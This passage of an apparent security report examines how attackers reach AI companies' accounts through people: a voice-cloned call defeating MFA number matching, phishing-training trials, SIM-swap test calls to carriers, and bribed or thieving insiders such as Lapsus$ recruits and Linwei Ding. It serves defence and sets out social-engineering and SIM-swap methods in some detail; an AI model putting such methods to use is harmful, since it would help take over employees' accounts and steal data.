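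Shapland found one of the leader's passwords in old public data breaches, and it still worked for the company account. Number matching was the remaining obstacle. Shapland used AI to clone the voice of one of the company's senior IT staff from an online recording of a conference talk. He then called the leader in that voice and said that the prompt was part of some maintenance. The leader typed in the number, which gave Shapland access to the leader's email and to 15 years of his material in the company's document store.

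The case proves that number matching can fail against a caller, but not that the call succeeded because of the cloned voice. Shapland made no comparison call in an unfamiliar voice, and the leader might have obeyed any polite person who claimed to be from IT. The case is also a single success that the tester chose for an article, so it doesn't show how often such calls fail.

Of the two breaches in 2022, number matching would probably have stopped the one in which a contractor pressed "approve" out of exhaustion. It might well have failed at Cisco, where the callers had several days to win the employee's trust and could have asked the employee to enter a number as easily as to tap "approve".

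### Does phishing training work?

The standard defence against deception is staff training. Many organisations send their employees fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake. Two large trials have tested this training by assigning it at random, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck should be due to the training.

The newer trial took place at UC San Diego Health in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 19,789 employees, who received eight monthly emails drawn from a set of ten. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after clicking. The fifth, the control group, saw only an error message that didn't mention phishing.

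The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The effect is real (the odds of clicking were about 9.5% lower, with a 95% interval of 5% to 14%), but it hardly matters in practice. If an attacker emails fifty untrained employees who each have a 10% chance of clicking, about the median for a campaign in San Diego, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points, that only falls to 98.7%.

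The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one fake message. The main danger of AI-written emails could be that an attacker can easily produce many versions, which improves the chance of finding one that works like the holiday message. That is an inference from the range of click rates, as the trial didn't compare AI-written emails with human ones.

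Training had mixed results against the emails closest to credential theft. About 1% of people in the trained groups clicked on a message about a compromised login account, compared with 3.4% of the control group. But training brought no clear benefit for the Outlook password message, and one trained group did noticeably worse than the control group.

Ho and colleagues found two reasons for the small effect. Employees saw the training only if they clicked, so about nine in ten didn't see it in a typical month. Those who reached the page mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure how much such a programme helps when staff are busy, which is probably what an employer wants to know, rather than how much a person could learn by paying attention.

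Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. This may mean that attention helps, but people who finish exercises may simply be more careful to begin with. Staff who completed more of the static pages later clicked more often, which also suggests that completion is a poor guide to learning. Employees who had taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

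The older trial had a worse result, because employees assigned to training fell for more fake emails than the rest. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the trial, which took place at a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months from July 2019, 14,733 employees received eight fake emails each. Half were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. They also entered a password or took a similarly dangerous step 2,730 times, against 2,155, which is 27% more.

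One possible reason the training made people worse is that it reassured them. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and 151 answered. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company's systems had caught a real attack and would catch the next one too. This explanation is tentative because so few people answered. The training was also voluntary, so the trial did not test compulsory lessons.

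Hydari and colleagues' result is closer to that of the older trial. They estimate that a click followed by the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because every click led to the page, so there was no untrained group and the records can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. The data also end in early 2020. The study also found that pages that appealed to emotion, or plainly asked people to report suspicious messages, could remove most of the increase.

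These results do not make a strong case that training prevents clicks. Ho and colleagues point out that the more favourable studies mostly used volunteers in laboratories or had no proper control group. They also cite a later, smaller study by Lain's group, in which training helped a little, but no more than emails that warned staff of the consequences of failing again. For most people, the training may serve only as a reminder that phishing exists.

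Warnings on the emails did much better. In the older trial, the third of employees who saw no warning on the fake emails clicked 3,964 times, while the third who saw a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, or 64% fewer. A longer banner that gave reasons did no better. The real benefit may be smaller, because the company put these banners only on its own fake emails, and some staff may have learned that a banner meant a test.

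### The case for training: reports

Defenders of training reasonably object that clicks are the wrong thing to count. A phishing campaign usually reaches many people at once. If one of them reports it quickly, the security team can block the email and the fake site for everyone else, so it matters less that a few colleagues would have clicked. Ho and colleagues recorded clicks and time spent on the training pages but don't list reports among their data, so their trial can't settle this argument.

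The older trial provides good evidence that reporting works. The company added a button to its mail program for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. In the last five months, their reports exposed 252 real campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

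The extra work was also modest, because an automatic filter handled most reports and left IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. Employees who heard back after correctly reporting a malicious email went on to report more. That comparison is slightly biased in favour of feedback, because the researchers put people who had only reported harmless emails in the other group.

But these results are mostly about a button and a quick reply, and a company can have both without sending anyone to a training page. Hydari and colleagues estimate the effect of training itself: a click followed by the page raised the chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points. That is a noticeable improvement, since staff at that university reported 5.6% of the fake emails overall, but the accompanying increase in clicking may be several times as large. Whether the training is still worthwhile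 depends on how much damage one click can do, which should be fairly little at a company with phishing-resistant sign-in.

Another, more practical argument for training is that filters can miss malicious emails. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that Scott Currie, who runs security at UC San Diego Health, where the newer trial took place, still relies on both technology and training. Staff there receive about 30 million emails a month, and a filter blocks half of them. Even if the filter were 99.9% effective, roughly 15,000 malicious emails could get through. Staff will have to deal with those, so it makes sense to give them some training.

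Cisco Talos calls user education "paramount" and recommends teaching employees how the real support staff will contact them, what to do about a prompt they didn't cause, and whom to tell. None of the three large studies tested instructions like these. Such instructions seem more promising than lessons in spotting fakes, because an employee can follow a rule such as "support will never ask you to approve a prompt" without judging whether the caller sounds genuine.

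It is unclear how well these findings apply to AI companies. Lain and colleagues doubt whether their results apply to firms with very specialised IT workers, such as software companies. In their trial, office staff who used computers all day reported 22% of the fake emails, while staff who mostly used a single program, such as shop workers, reported 7.6%. Researchers and engineers might therefore be good at reporting. But staff can't report a call to their private mobile by clicking a button, so a company that wants reports of calls has to give them a number or chat channel that they will remember under pressure.

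### From persuasion to a working login

Experiments on deception usually measure one step, such as a click, but a thief needs several steps to succeed. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails but submitted credentials in only about 3% of the cases where the campaign tracked submissions. A real attacker who obtained those credentials would still need the second factor.

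The same caution applies to research on whether AI can persuade people, because changing an opinion or giving money after talking to an AI is not the same as handing over a working login. In Shapland's test, the attack needed the voice, but also an old password that still worked, a prompt that arrived during the call, and a second factor that could be passed on in conversation. If the leader had used a security key, he would have had no number to type in, even if he believed everything he heard. More persuasive AI makes attacks more likely to succeed at the steps where a person has a choice, so the best use of this research is probably to find those steps and remove them.

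Surveys don't fill the gap, because people can report only what they believed about a call. Hurley reports that in a survey of 5,000 adults by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, about 36% said they had received a deepfake phone or video call, and 29% of those said the caller had pretended to be a colleague or employer. Some of those who said yes probably mistook an ordinary scammer for a machine, and anyone completely fooled by a cloned voice would have answered "no".

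A better test of how much the voice adds would be to call employees at random in either a cloned voice or an unfamiliar one, make the same request, and count how many comply. Even that would be much gentler than the attack on Cisco, where callers came back for days. Lain and colleagues used emails written for the whole company rather than for individuals. Their partner company tried a fake message from the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion. An employer can hardly research one employee's life, call her repeatedly and frighten her into compliance for a trial, so experiments will tend to understate what a determined caller can do.

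AI companies also have to rely on small samples, because the people who matter most are few. If a company has twenty employees who can approve access to model weights, and all twenty hang up on a tester, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% per call, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a thief who called all twenty would have a 95% chance of deceiving at least one.

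## SIM swapping: test calls to phone companies, and criminal cases

With a SIM swap, an attacker can get an employee's one-time codes without contacting the employee or the employer's help desk, because he deceives someone at the phone company. The employer can't train the phone company's staff or decide how they verify callers.

### How a phone number moves

A SIM is a chip that identifies a customer to a phone network. The phone company, or carrier, links each number to only one SIM at a time. When a customer changes phones, a customer service representative can switch the number to a new SIM. The old phone then loses service, and all calls and texts go to the new phone.

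Customers can also take their number to another carrier, known as porting out. The new carrier asks the old one for the number, and the old one checks the request and releases it. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) notes that a swap within one carrier typically takes no more than two hours and is often instant, while porting out can take several days. A swap within one carrier presumably suits criminals better because the victim has less time to notice.

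In both cases the carrier follows instructions from anyone it believes is the account holder. Replacing the plastic card with an eSIM, a SIM built into the phone, doesn't change this. *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022) describes how an attacker can pose as the customer, order an eSIM, download it to their own phone and take over the number. How hard that is depends on how the carrier checks identity and on national rules.

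After a SIM swap, the attacker receives one-time codes sent to the number by text or call, and any password-reset codes or links sent to it. He can also make calls from the number. He does not get the contents of the old phone. Nor does he get app codes or approval prompts, because those depend on the enrolled device rather than the number. But some services let users move the app to a new phone by entering a code from a text message, and there a SIM swap can give the attacker the app as well.

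### The Princeton test

Lee and colleagues at Princeton University studied how five US carriers decide whether a caller is the real customer. They created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at every carrier, for a total of 50 accounts. They used each account for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service and asked for each number to be moved to a new SIM that the researchers held.

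The callers played a weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number, but could pay money into the victim's account and trick the victim into calling a number of his choice. They followed a script and used no persuasion beyond continuing the call after a wrong answer. When they couldn't answer a question, they said they had forgotten or guessed wrongly.

The carriers' questions varied. Depending on the company, representatives asked for:

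- a PIN or password, or the answer to a security question
- a one-time code sent by text or email
- a street address, email address or date of birth
- the account's activation date, its last payment, or the last four digits of a payment card
- the serial number of the phone or SIM
- phone numbers from recent calls

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
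| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No successful identity check (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No successful identity check (3) |

The three major carriers failed because they verified callers using facts that an outsider could create. An attacker could add money to a prepaid account without proving their identity, and would then know the last payment. An attacker could also learn a recent call by getting the victim to dial a certain number. The other two carriers did not ask for facts like these, and the simulated attacker could not answer any of their questions. The attacker still succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, because representatives went ahead without a correct answer, and some forgot to ask for one.

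A caller also had to pass only one check, even after failing others. Asking for a PIN first therefore gave customers little protection, because a caller who didn't know it got an easier question. Some representatives helped callers, including one at AT&T who gave away the month of the last payment and said whether the caller's guesses at the day were getting closer. The carriers' software evidently allowed all this, since it let representatives change the SIM before the caller had passed any check. Lee and colleagues recommend better staff training, but stress that carriers also need technical safeguards.

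Overall, 39 of the 50 attempts (78%) succeeded. Lee and colleagues record on the project's website that Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, later cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. That claim is much broader than the evidence, which comes from calls about prepaid accounts at five carriers in one summer. With only ten calls per carrier, the difference between Tracfone and US Mobile could be luck. The result for the major carriers is firmer, because all thirty calls succeeded, so the true success rate for such calls was probably above 90%.

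Real attackers could have done better than the assistants, since many know more about their victims and can fake the victim's caller ID. But prepaid accounts made up only 21% of US mobile connections at the time, and well-paid researchers at AI companies are more likely to have monthly contracts. Lee and colleagues tried one contract account at each of the three major carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to establish a rate. Carriers have also changed their practices since then. In January 2020, T-Mobile told Lee's team that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

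### What a stolen number opened

Lee and colleagues then examined what a thief could do with a stolen number. They used a public list of websites that offered multi-factor authentication, 361 of which could send codes by text. The researchers were able to open accounts at 145 of those 361 and work through the sign-in and recovery steps.

At 83 of the 145 sites, the recommended or compulsory settings let someone with the password and the phone number take over the account. Seventeen sites allowed settings under which the phone number alone was enough, because one text message could reset the password and another could supply the second factor. Thirteen of these recommended such settings or used them by default.

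Ten sites recommended a strong second factor but also suggested a weak one, such as text messages, as a backup. Seven signed users up for text codes without telling them, and those codes stayed active even if the user later chose a stronger method. A company can make the same mistake by giving staff security keys but leaving text codes on for people who forget their keys.

The sample represents consumer accounts better than workplace logins, since the researchers had to leave out sites that required a business subscription. In the published version of their study, Lee and colleagues also looked at business sign-in products from three vendors, and concluded that two gave users too little control over the balance between security and convenience.

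A thief doesn't always need to deceive the carrier, because carriers reassign abandoned numbers to new customers, who then receive any codes still meant for the previous owner. *Security policy audits* (2022), a later paper that reviews the Princeton work, reports that 100 of 259 such numbers were linked to leaked login credentials. An employee who changes numbers but forgets to update an old account could be exposed this way years later.

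### Criminal cases

The test calls could show only how honest representatives handle dishonest callers. A bribed representative can make the swap without asking any questions. *SIM Hijacking*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, mentions that people inside phone companies are sometimes involved, but gives no cases or figures. It is unclear how common this is.

The prosecution of Noah Urban, a Florida man who belonged to the gang Scattered Spider, is better evidence of how SIM swapping relates to attacks on companies. A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in August 2025, two more than prosecutors had requested (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Palm Coast Hacker Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison* (2025), Urban was involved in stealing cryptocurrency from at least 59 people between August 2022 and March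 2023, with losses of more than $13 million. He and others used SIM swaps against the victims and then emptied their accounts.

During the same months, he belonged to a group that sent phishing text messages to employees of companies across the country. The group logged in with the credentials it collected and stole company data. It then used that data, along with other leaked information, to get into individuals' cryptocurrency accounts. The Justice Department describes no case in which the group used a SIM swap to get into a company account, and doesn't explain how the group got carriers to move the numbers.

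It is also unclear how much of the $13 million came from SIM swaps. Krebs on Security reports that the Florida prosecutors had tied SIM swaps to at least $800,000 taken from five victims. The rest may include money from other SIM swaps, but some of it probably came from accounts the gang opened with stolen data alone.

Even so, the case shows that one group had the skills for both kinds of attack. The Record describes Scattered Spider as best known for deceiving IT help desks and using SIM swaps to get past second factors. CyberScoop's *Florida man gets 10 years in prison in first Scattered Spider sentencing* reports that Urban was part of a conspiracy that involved four other defendants and ran from September 2021 to April 2023. A gang like this could use a SIM swap when a company still accepted text codes, and call the help desk when it didn't.

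### Carrier rules and locks

The FCC adopted rules against SIM swapping and fraudulent porting in November 2023, citing the Princeton study more than 50 times. The rules require carriers to use secure methods of identifying customers and to notify customers immediately when someone asks to move their number.

The rules have taken three years to come into force. The FCC (2023) published them that December but postponed several provisions indefinitely because they involved collecting information, which needs separate government approval. Carriers were to comply with the rest by July 2024. Trade associations asked for more time, and the FCC granted part of their request, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024). On 17 November 2026 the FCC announced that the revised rules were in effect and that carriers must comply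 by 17 December, as National Law Review's *FCC SIM Swap and Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadline Set for Dec. 17* (2026) reports.

Carriers must now offer every customer a free account lock that blocks SIM changes and porting. This is an improvement on 2019, when Lee and colleagues asked all five carriers for extra protection on prepaid accounts and none had any to offer. But customers have to turn the lock on themselves, and an attacker can get past it with one extra request if a representative will remove it after asking the same weak questions.

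The notices are also limited, because a swap can take effect within minutes and a customer who is asleep or in a meeting may read the warning too late. Lee and colleagues suggested that carriers could delay a swap by 24 hours after a caller fails an identity check, and notify the customer in the meantime. That would give the customer time to respond, but it would also delay swaps for honest customers who have forgotten their PIN.

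### Reported losses

The FBI collects complaints from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures for SIM swapping:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million |

Reported losses from SIM swapping fell by 64% in two years, while complaints fell by only 10%. Reported losses from all internet crime rose by about two-thirds over the same period, so a general drop in reporting probably doesn't explain the fall. Carriers may have got better at stopping the most damaging swaps, or criminals may have switched to methods such as phone phishing. A few large thefts can also change the total greatly, as the $13 million in Urban's case suggests.

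The figures almost certainly understate the problem. They include only complaints made to the FBI, which assigns each one to a single type of crime, so a SIM swap that leads to a cryptocurrency theft or a data breach may well appear under one of those headings instead. The FBI also defines SIM swapping as the use of social engineering against carriers, which leaves it unclear where a swap by a bribed employee belongs. Dollar losses are also a poor measure for an AI company, because a stolen research document may never appear as a loss.

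### Who controls each defence

| Defence | Who controls it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No codes by text or voice call | The company | Recovery by phone number, if still allowed |
| No phone number as a recovery route | The company | Help-desk checks that rely on the number |
| Stronger identity checks before a SIM change | The carrier | Staff who ignore the checks or take bribes |
| Immediate notice of a SIM change | The carrier | Swaps that finish before the customer reads it |
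| Account lock | The carrier offers it, the employee turns it on | Anyone who can get the lock removed |
| No text codes on personal accounts | The employee | Services that offer nothing better |

The first two are the most reliable because they don't depend on how well a carrier checks its callers. If the identity provider never sends a code or reset link to a phone number, a thief who takes over the number receives nothing he can use to sign in. The company has to apply this to every route into its systems, including applications outside single sign-on and emergency accounts for administrators.

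The help desk is the easiest of these routes to overlook. A company that has stopped using text codes may still verify employees by calling the number on file, and after a SIM swap the attacker answers that call. This strengthens the case for making video or in-person checks permanent for staff with access to model weights. It also helps if employees know to alert the security team from another device when their phone suddenly loses service.

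These changes stop attackers from using SIM swaps to get directly into company accounts, but employees' personal email, cloud storage and bank accounts may still accept text codes, and the employer can't change their settings. Attackers can reach a company through such accounts. The Cisco breach began in an employee's personal Google account, and a thief could use a SIM swap to break into a similar one. Even if phishing-resistant sign-in makes any work password saved there useless on its own, the employee's private messages and files might still contain work documents.

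An employer can reduce this risk by stopping work browsers from saving passwords to personal accounts, giving staff security keys for private use, and asking them to turn on their carrier's free lock.

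## Insider recruitment: court records and official inquiries

Attackers who can't deceive a phone company's staff, or an AI company's, can try paying them. With a willing insider they need no cover story, and many of the usual signs of a stolen login never appear, because the right person is signing in. Which defences can work depends on what the insider does. An insider may:

- sell a login, or approve a prompt so that an outsider can sign in
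- look something up or change a record for pay, using their own account
- copy files for a new employer, their own company or a foreign state
- get the job under a false identity in the first place

An official US inquiry into Lapsus$, the gang Uber blamed for its 2022 breach, covers insiders who sold their logins or were paid for favours. Among court cases about copied files, the closest to a training cluster is that of Linwei Ding, who took Google's designs for the computers that train its models. Neither involves an applicant with a false identity, so the points below about fake applicants are inferences from how accounts work.

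### Lapsus$ and the market for access

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studies serious incidents, consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The review describes Lapsus$ as a loose group, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers. Its members also had ties to other gangs, so the Board studied several groups together and often doesn't say which one did what.

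Some of these gangs paid employees and contractors of the companies they were attacking, who handed over logins, approved sign-in requests, or used their own internal access to do what the attacker wanted. Lapsus$ advertised for such people and offered insiders at several phone companies as much as $20,000 a week to perform SIM swaps.

That was an advertised price, and it doesn't show that anyone was paid. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence of anyone paying Lapsus$ a ransom but couldn't rule it out, and other experts said some victims had paid. The gang may have been promising money it didn't have, although gangs in the study also stole cryptocurrency. The Board's account of recruitment doesn't name or count the insiders, or explain how their employers discovered them.

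Lapsus$ also hijacked the accounts of phone company staff and contractors, then used the companies' customer management tools to carry out SIM swaps. It once tried to use this kind of access to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Department of Defense, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. The evidence comes from screenshots that the attackers shared privately and a journalist saw. The same protection would presumably have stopped a bribed employee too, so this is limited evidence that a company can protect its most valuable records even from someone with an insider's tools.

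An employee who sells a login may not know who will use it, because initial access brokers, who sell logins to other criminals, get some of them by recruiting insiders. The employee may also work for a different company from the one under attack. Many firms outsource customer support or technical work to companies whose staff need access to the client's systems. The Board found that clients didn't always include these suppliers in their security planning. In January 2022 an attacker got into an outsourced support contractor's computer and used it to get into a service provider's internal tools, aiming to reach the provider's customers. The Board doesn't describe that case as bribery, but a willing contractor could have given the attacker the same access.

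### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that carries traffic within that supercomputer. The charges concerned designs rather than model weights, but a rival could use such designs to build a training cluster. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Ding's own company told people about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

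Figures for how much he took differ, mainly because some are for files and others for pages. The 2024 indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice raised this to more than 1,000 in 2025. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the uploads began on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* puts the salary at about $14,800 a month, roughly a sixth of what Lapsus$ was offering for SIM swaps. The US Department of Justice also alleged that potential investors were told Ding owned 20% of the company. He spent almost five months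 in China from late October 2022, meeting investors, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

According to the US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, Google required every device to identify itself before joining the company network and every employee to use two-factor authentication. It also monitored and logged certain data transfers, and kept records of badge use and of the internet addresses from which employees logged in. These precautions did not stop Ding from uploading files for nearly a year. The indictment followed an internal investigation by Google, according to SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026), but Ding had already left with the files by the time of the charges.

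In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood. The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, but this doesn't settle the appeal.

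Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The sentence was harsher than the recommended zero to six months, but someone who expects to found a successful AI company might well think the risk worth taking.

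In his ruling on the espionage counts, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the first is even partly right, a more careful insider could probably have taken more and left less evidence.

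### Why stronger sign-in doesn't stop a willing insider

A sign-in check establishes who is asking for access. The checks seem to have identified Ding correctly, but they couldn't establish what he meant to do with the documents. A security key would also have confirmed only his identity.

Phishing-resistant sign-in makes it somewhat harder to sell a login. An insider with a security key has no code to read out to a buyer and must hand over the key itself or control of a company laptop, which takes more effort and may leave more evidence. This might raise the price of a bribe or deter a nervous employee. But phishing-resistant sign-in has no effect on someone who looks up a record for money from their own desk. The Cyber Safety Review Board has good reasons to recommend it, but they concern employees who are deceived or whose passwords are stolen.

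### How the defences fare against these cases

| Defence | Paid logins and favours, as with Lapsus$ | Ding | An applicant with a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer people worth bribing | Would have reduced what he could copy | Limits the damage |
| Short-lived permissions | Shorten the buyer's access | Little effect while he worked there | Little effect |
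| Download alerts | Help against bulk theft, but not SIM swaps | The best chance of stopping him | Help against bulk theft |
| Identity checks at hiring | No effect | No effect | The best chance of stopping the attack |
| Device location checks | Catch a careless buyer | Could have exposed his absence | Can expose someone working from the wrong country |
| Safe reporting of approaches | Helps if the gang contacts staff one by one | Little effect | No effect |
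| Prompt removal at departure | Stops former staff from selling live logins | No effect, as he already had the files | Ends access once the employer finds out |

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, Infobae reports. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google could have made the theft smaller by restricting it. Ding worked on this infrastructure and would have kept access to some of the files, but one engineer probably didn't need detailed documents on chips, networking and the software that runs them all. However, strict limits would slow down honest staff every day, because engineers often solve problems by reading other teams' work.

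Lapsus$ offered to pay insiders by the week, which suggests it wanted continuing access. If a permission expires after a day, the insider has to request it again, and each request creates a record that somebody might question. An employee with a plausible reason will still get it renewed. Two-person approval is a stronger obstacle because the gang must also bribe or deceive a second person.

**Download alerts.** Ding's thousand files over 49 weeks come to about 20 a week, which is hardly suspicious for an engineer. An alarm set to catch UNC6671's theft of a million files would probably have missed him. An alert on uploads to personal accounts would have had a better chance, since employees rarely have a good reason to move confidential designs there. Using his own employer's cloud service may have helped him avoid notice, because an upload there may look more like ordinary work. Alarms based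 on volume are much better suited to detecting theft of model weights, which are large files, than theft of a few pages of design notes.

Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, according to Mint. Google recorded both badge use and login addresses. A system that compared the two could raise an alarm when someone's badge opens a door in California and their laptop signs in from Beijing. Such a check would have shown that Ding was lying about where he was, which is a reason to ask questions but not proof of theft.

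Checking the location of a sign-in is less useful against outsiders who have bought a login. Gangs in the Cyber Safety Review Board's study used commercial VPN services to appear to be near their targets, which kept them from triggering "impossible travel" alerts. Allowing sign-in only from managed devices should be more effective, but it fails if the insider lets the buyer control a company laptop remotely.

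**Identity checks at hiring.** Identity checks matter a great deal against fake applicants, because an impostor who receives an account and a security key on the first day will pass every later sign-in check. A better check in 2019 would have made no difference in Ding's case, since he worked under his own name and had been at Google for three years before the first upload. The company can compare the applicant's face with an official ID, as some help desks do before a reset, and repeat the comparison when it hands over the laptop. Requiring new staff to collect their security key in person would be a modest inconvenience for people who will work near model weights.

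An employee who receives an offer may fear that reporting it will make them a suspect. A company can reduce this fear by promising not to punish anyone for receiving or answering a message, and by giving staff someone to call outside their own team. The benefit can be large when a gang contacts many people. Suppose it approaches 20 employees, and each has a 2% chance of accepting and a 20% chance of reporting the offer. If they decide independently, the gang has a 33% chance of recruiting at least one person, but the company has an almost 99% chance of receiving at least one report.

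Lapsus$ partly avoided this problem by advertising in public on its Telegram channel, which had tens of thousands of followers. Telegram is a messaging service, and anyone interested could reply there, so the gang didn't need to contact people who might refuse and tell the security team. But a security team can also read a public advertisement and learn which companies and jobs the gang is targeting.

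Reporting would probably not have helped with Ding, because a job offer is an ordinary event and he did not want to report it. A rule requiring staff to disclose outside work gives the company a clear reason to act once it learns of a second job, but until then the rule relies on the employee's honesty.

Closing accounts on an employee's last day prevents former staff from using or selling them. It would have come too late to stop Ding's copying, because his last upload was about eight months before he left. A company worried about copying also has to review a departing employee's past transfers, possibly going back many months.

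### The cost of watching staff

Larger companies often combine these measures into an insider-threat programme, where security, legal and personnel staff share information about possible misuse. Together they can notice what no single department would, for example that an engineer who has uploaded files to a personal account is also running another company. The programme also gives a few people a detailed view of their colleagues' working lives. Google's records covered when employees entered buildings, where they logged in and which files they moved to outside services.

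Most of the people who set off alarms will be innocent. Suppose 2,000 employees have access to sensitive files and two of them are stealing. An alarm that catches both thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 22 people, 20 of whom have done nothing wrong. If each of them faces a hostile interview, staff will learn to avoid unusual but useful work, and may become less willing to report a recruitment offer or admit a mistake. Losing those reports would hurt the company because they are one of the few defences against recruitment that don't depend on monitoring.

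Monitoring is easier to justify when it tracks data rather than people. A rule that flags any transfer of chip designs to a personal account applies to everybody and doesn't require anyone to read private messages. Staff should know what the company records and who can see it. The company also needs to distinguish between breaking a rule and committing a crime. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer argued at the start of the trial that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into criminal law. The jury disagreed in his case, but plenty of employees break rules about files out of haste or convenience.

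Cases like Ding's also encourage suspicion of Chinese staff in general, which would be unfair and work badly. If 400 of the 2,000 employees came from one country and both thieves were among them, suspecting the whole group would still be wrong for 398 of them. It would also miss every thief from elsewhere, and Lapsus$ recruited with money, which appeals to people of any nationality. The warning signs in Ding's case were a secret second job, uploads to a personal account and false badge records, all of which a company can look for without knowing where employees were born.

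Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent from his trial, and the judge rejected the claim in June, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors had told the public that Ding stole on behalf of China's government, but the judge later acquitted him on the espionage counts because the evidence for his intent was insufficient. This is a good reason for employers to be careful too, since a company investigating one of its own engineers will usually have much less evidence than the prosecutors had.

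### Insiders nobody hears about

Public records contain insiders who were caught and recruitment offers that somebody reported. Ding was using his work at Google to pitch a company to investors, which made him unusually visible. Someone who quietly gave the same files to an existing employer would have been harder to find. Lapsus$, also unusually, publicised its attacks and its recruitment. Gangs that approach people privately leave less evidence for investigators to study.

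The Cyber Safety Review Board complains of chronic under-reporting by private companies. Some known victims of Lapsus$ declined to take part in its inquiry, and the Board had no power to compel them. An employer that discovers a bribed contractor may prefer to end the contract quietly, particularly if customers would ask what else the contractor had seen.

The known cases therefore can't show what share of employees would accept a bribe, or how many have. They probably also make insiders look clumsier than they are, since careful ones are less likely to be caught. Ding uploaded files to an account in his own name, so an AI company that tested its alarms only against his methods might miss a more careful insider.

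## Protocol analysis: why security keys defeat fake sign-in pages, and what they leave open

The protocol behind security keys makes them very effective against fake sign-in pages. They do little against an insider who colludes with the attacker, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that very few technical controls can prevent such collusion.

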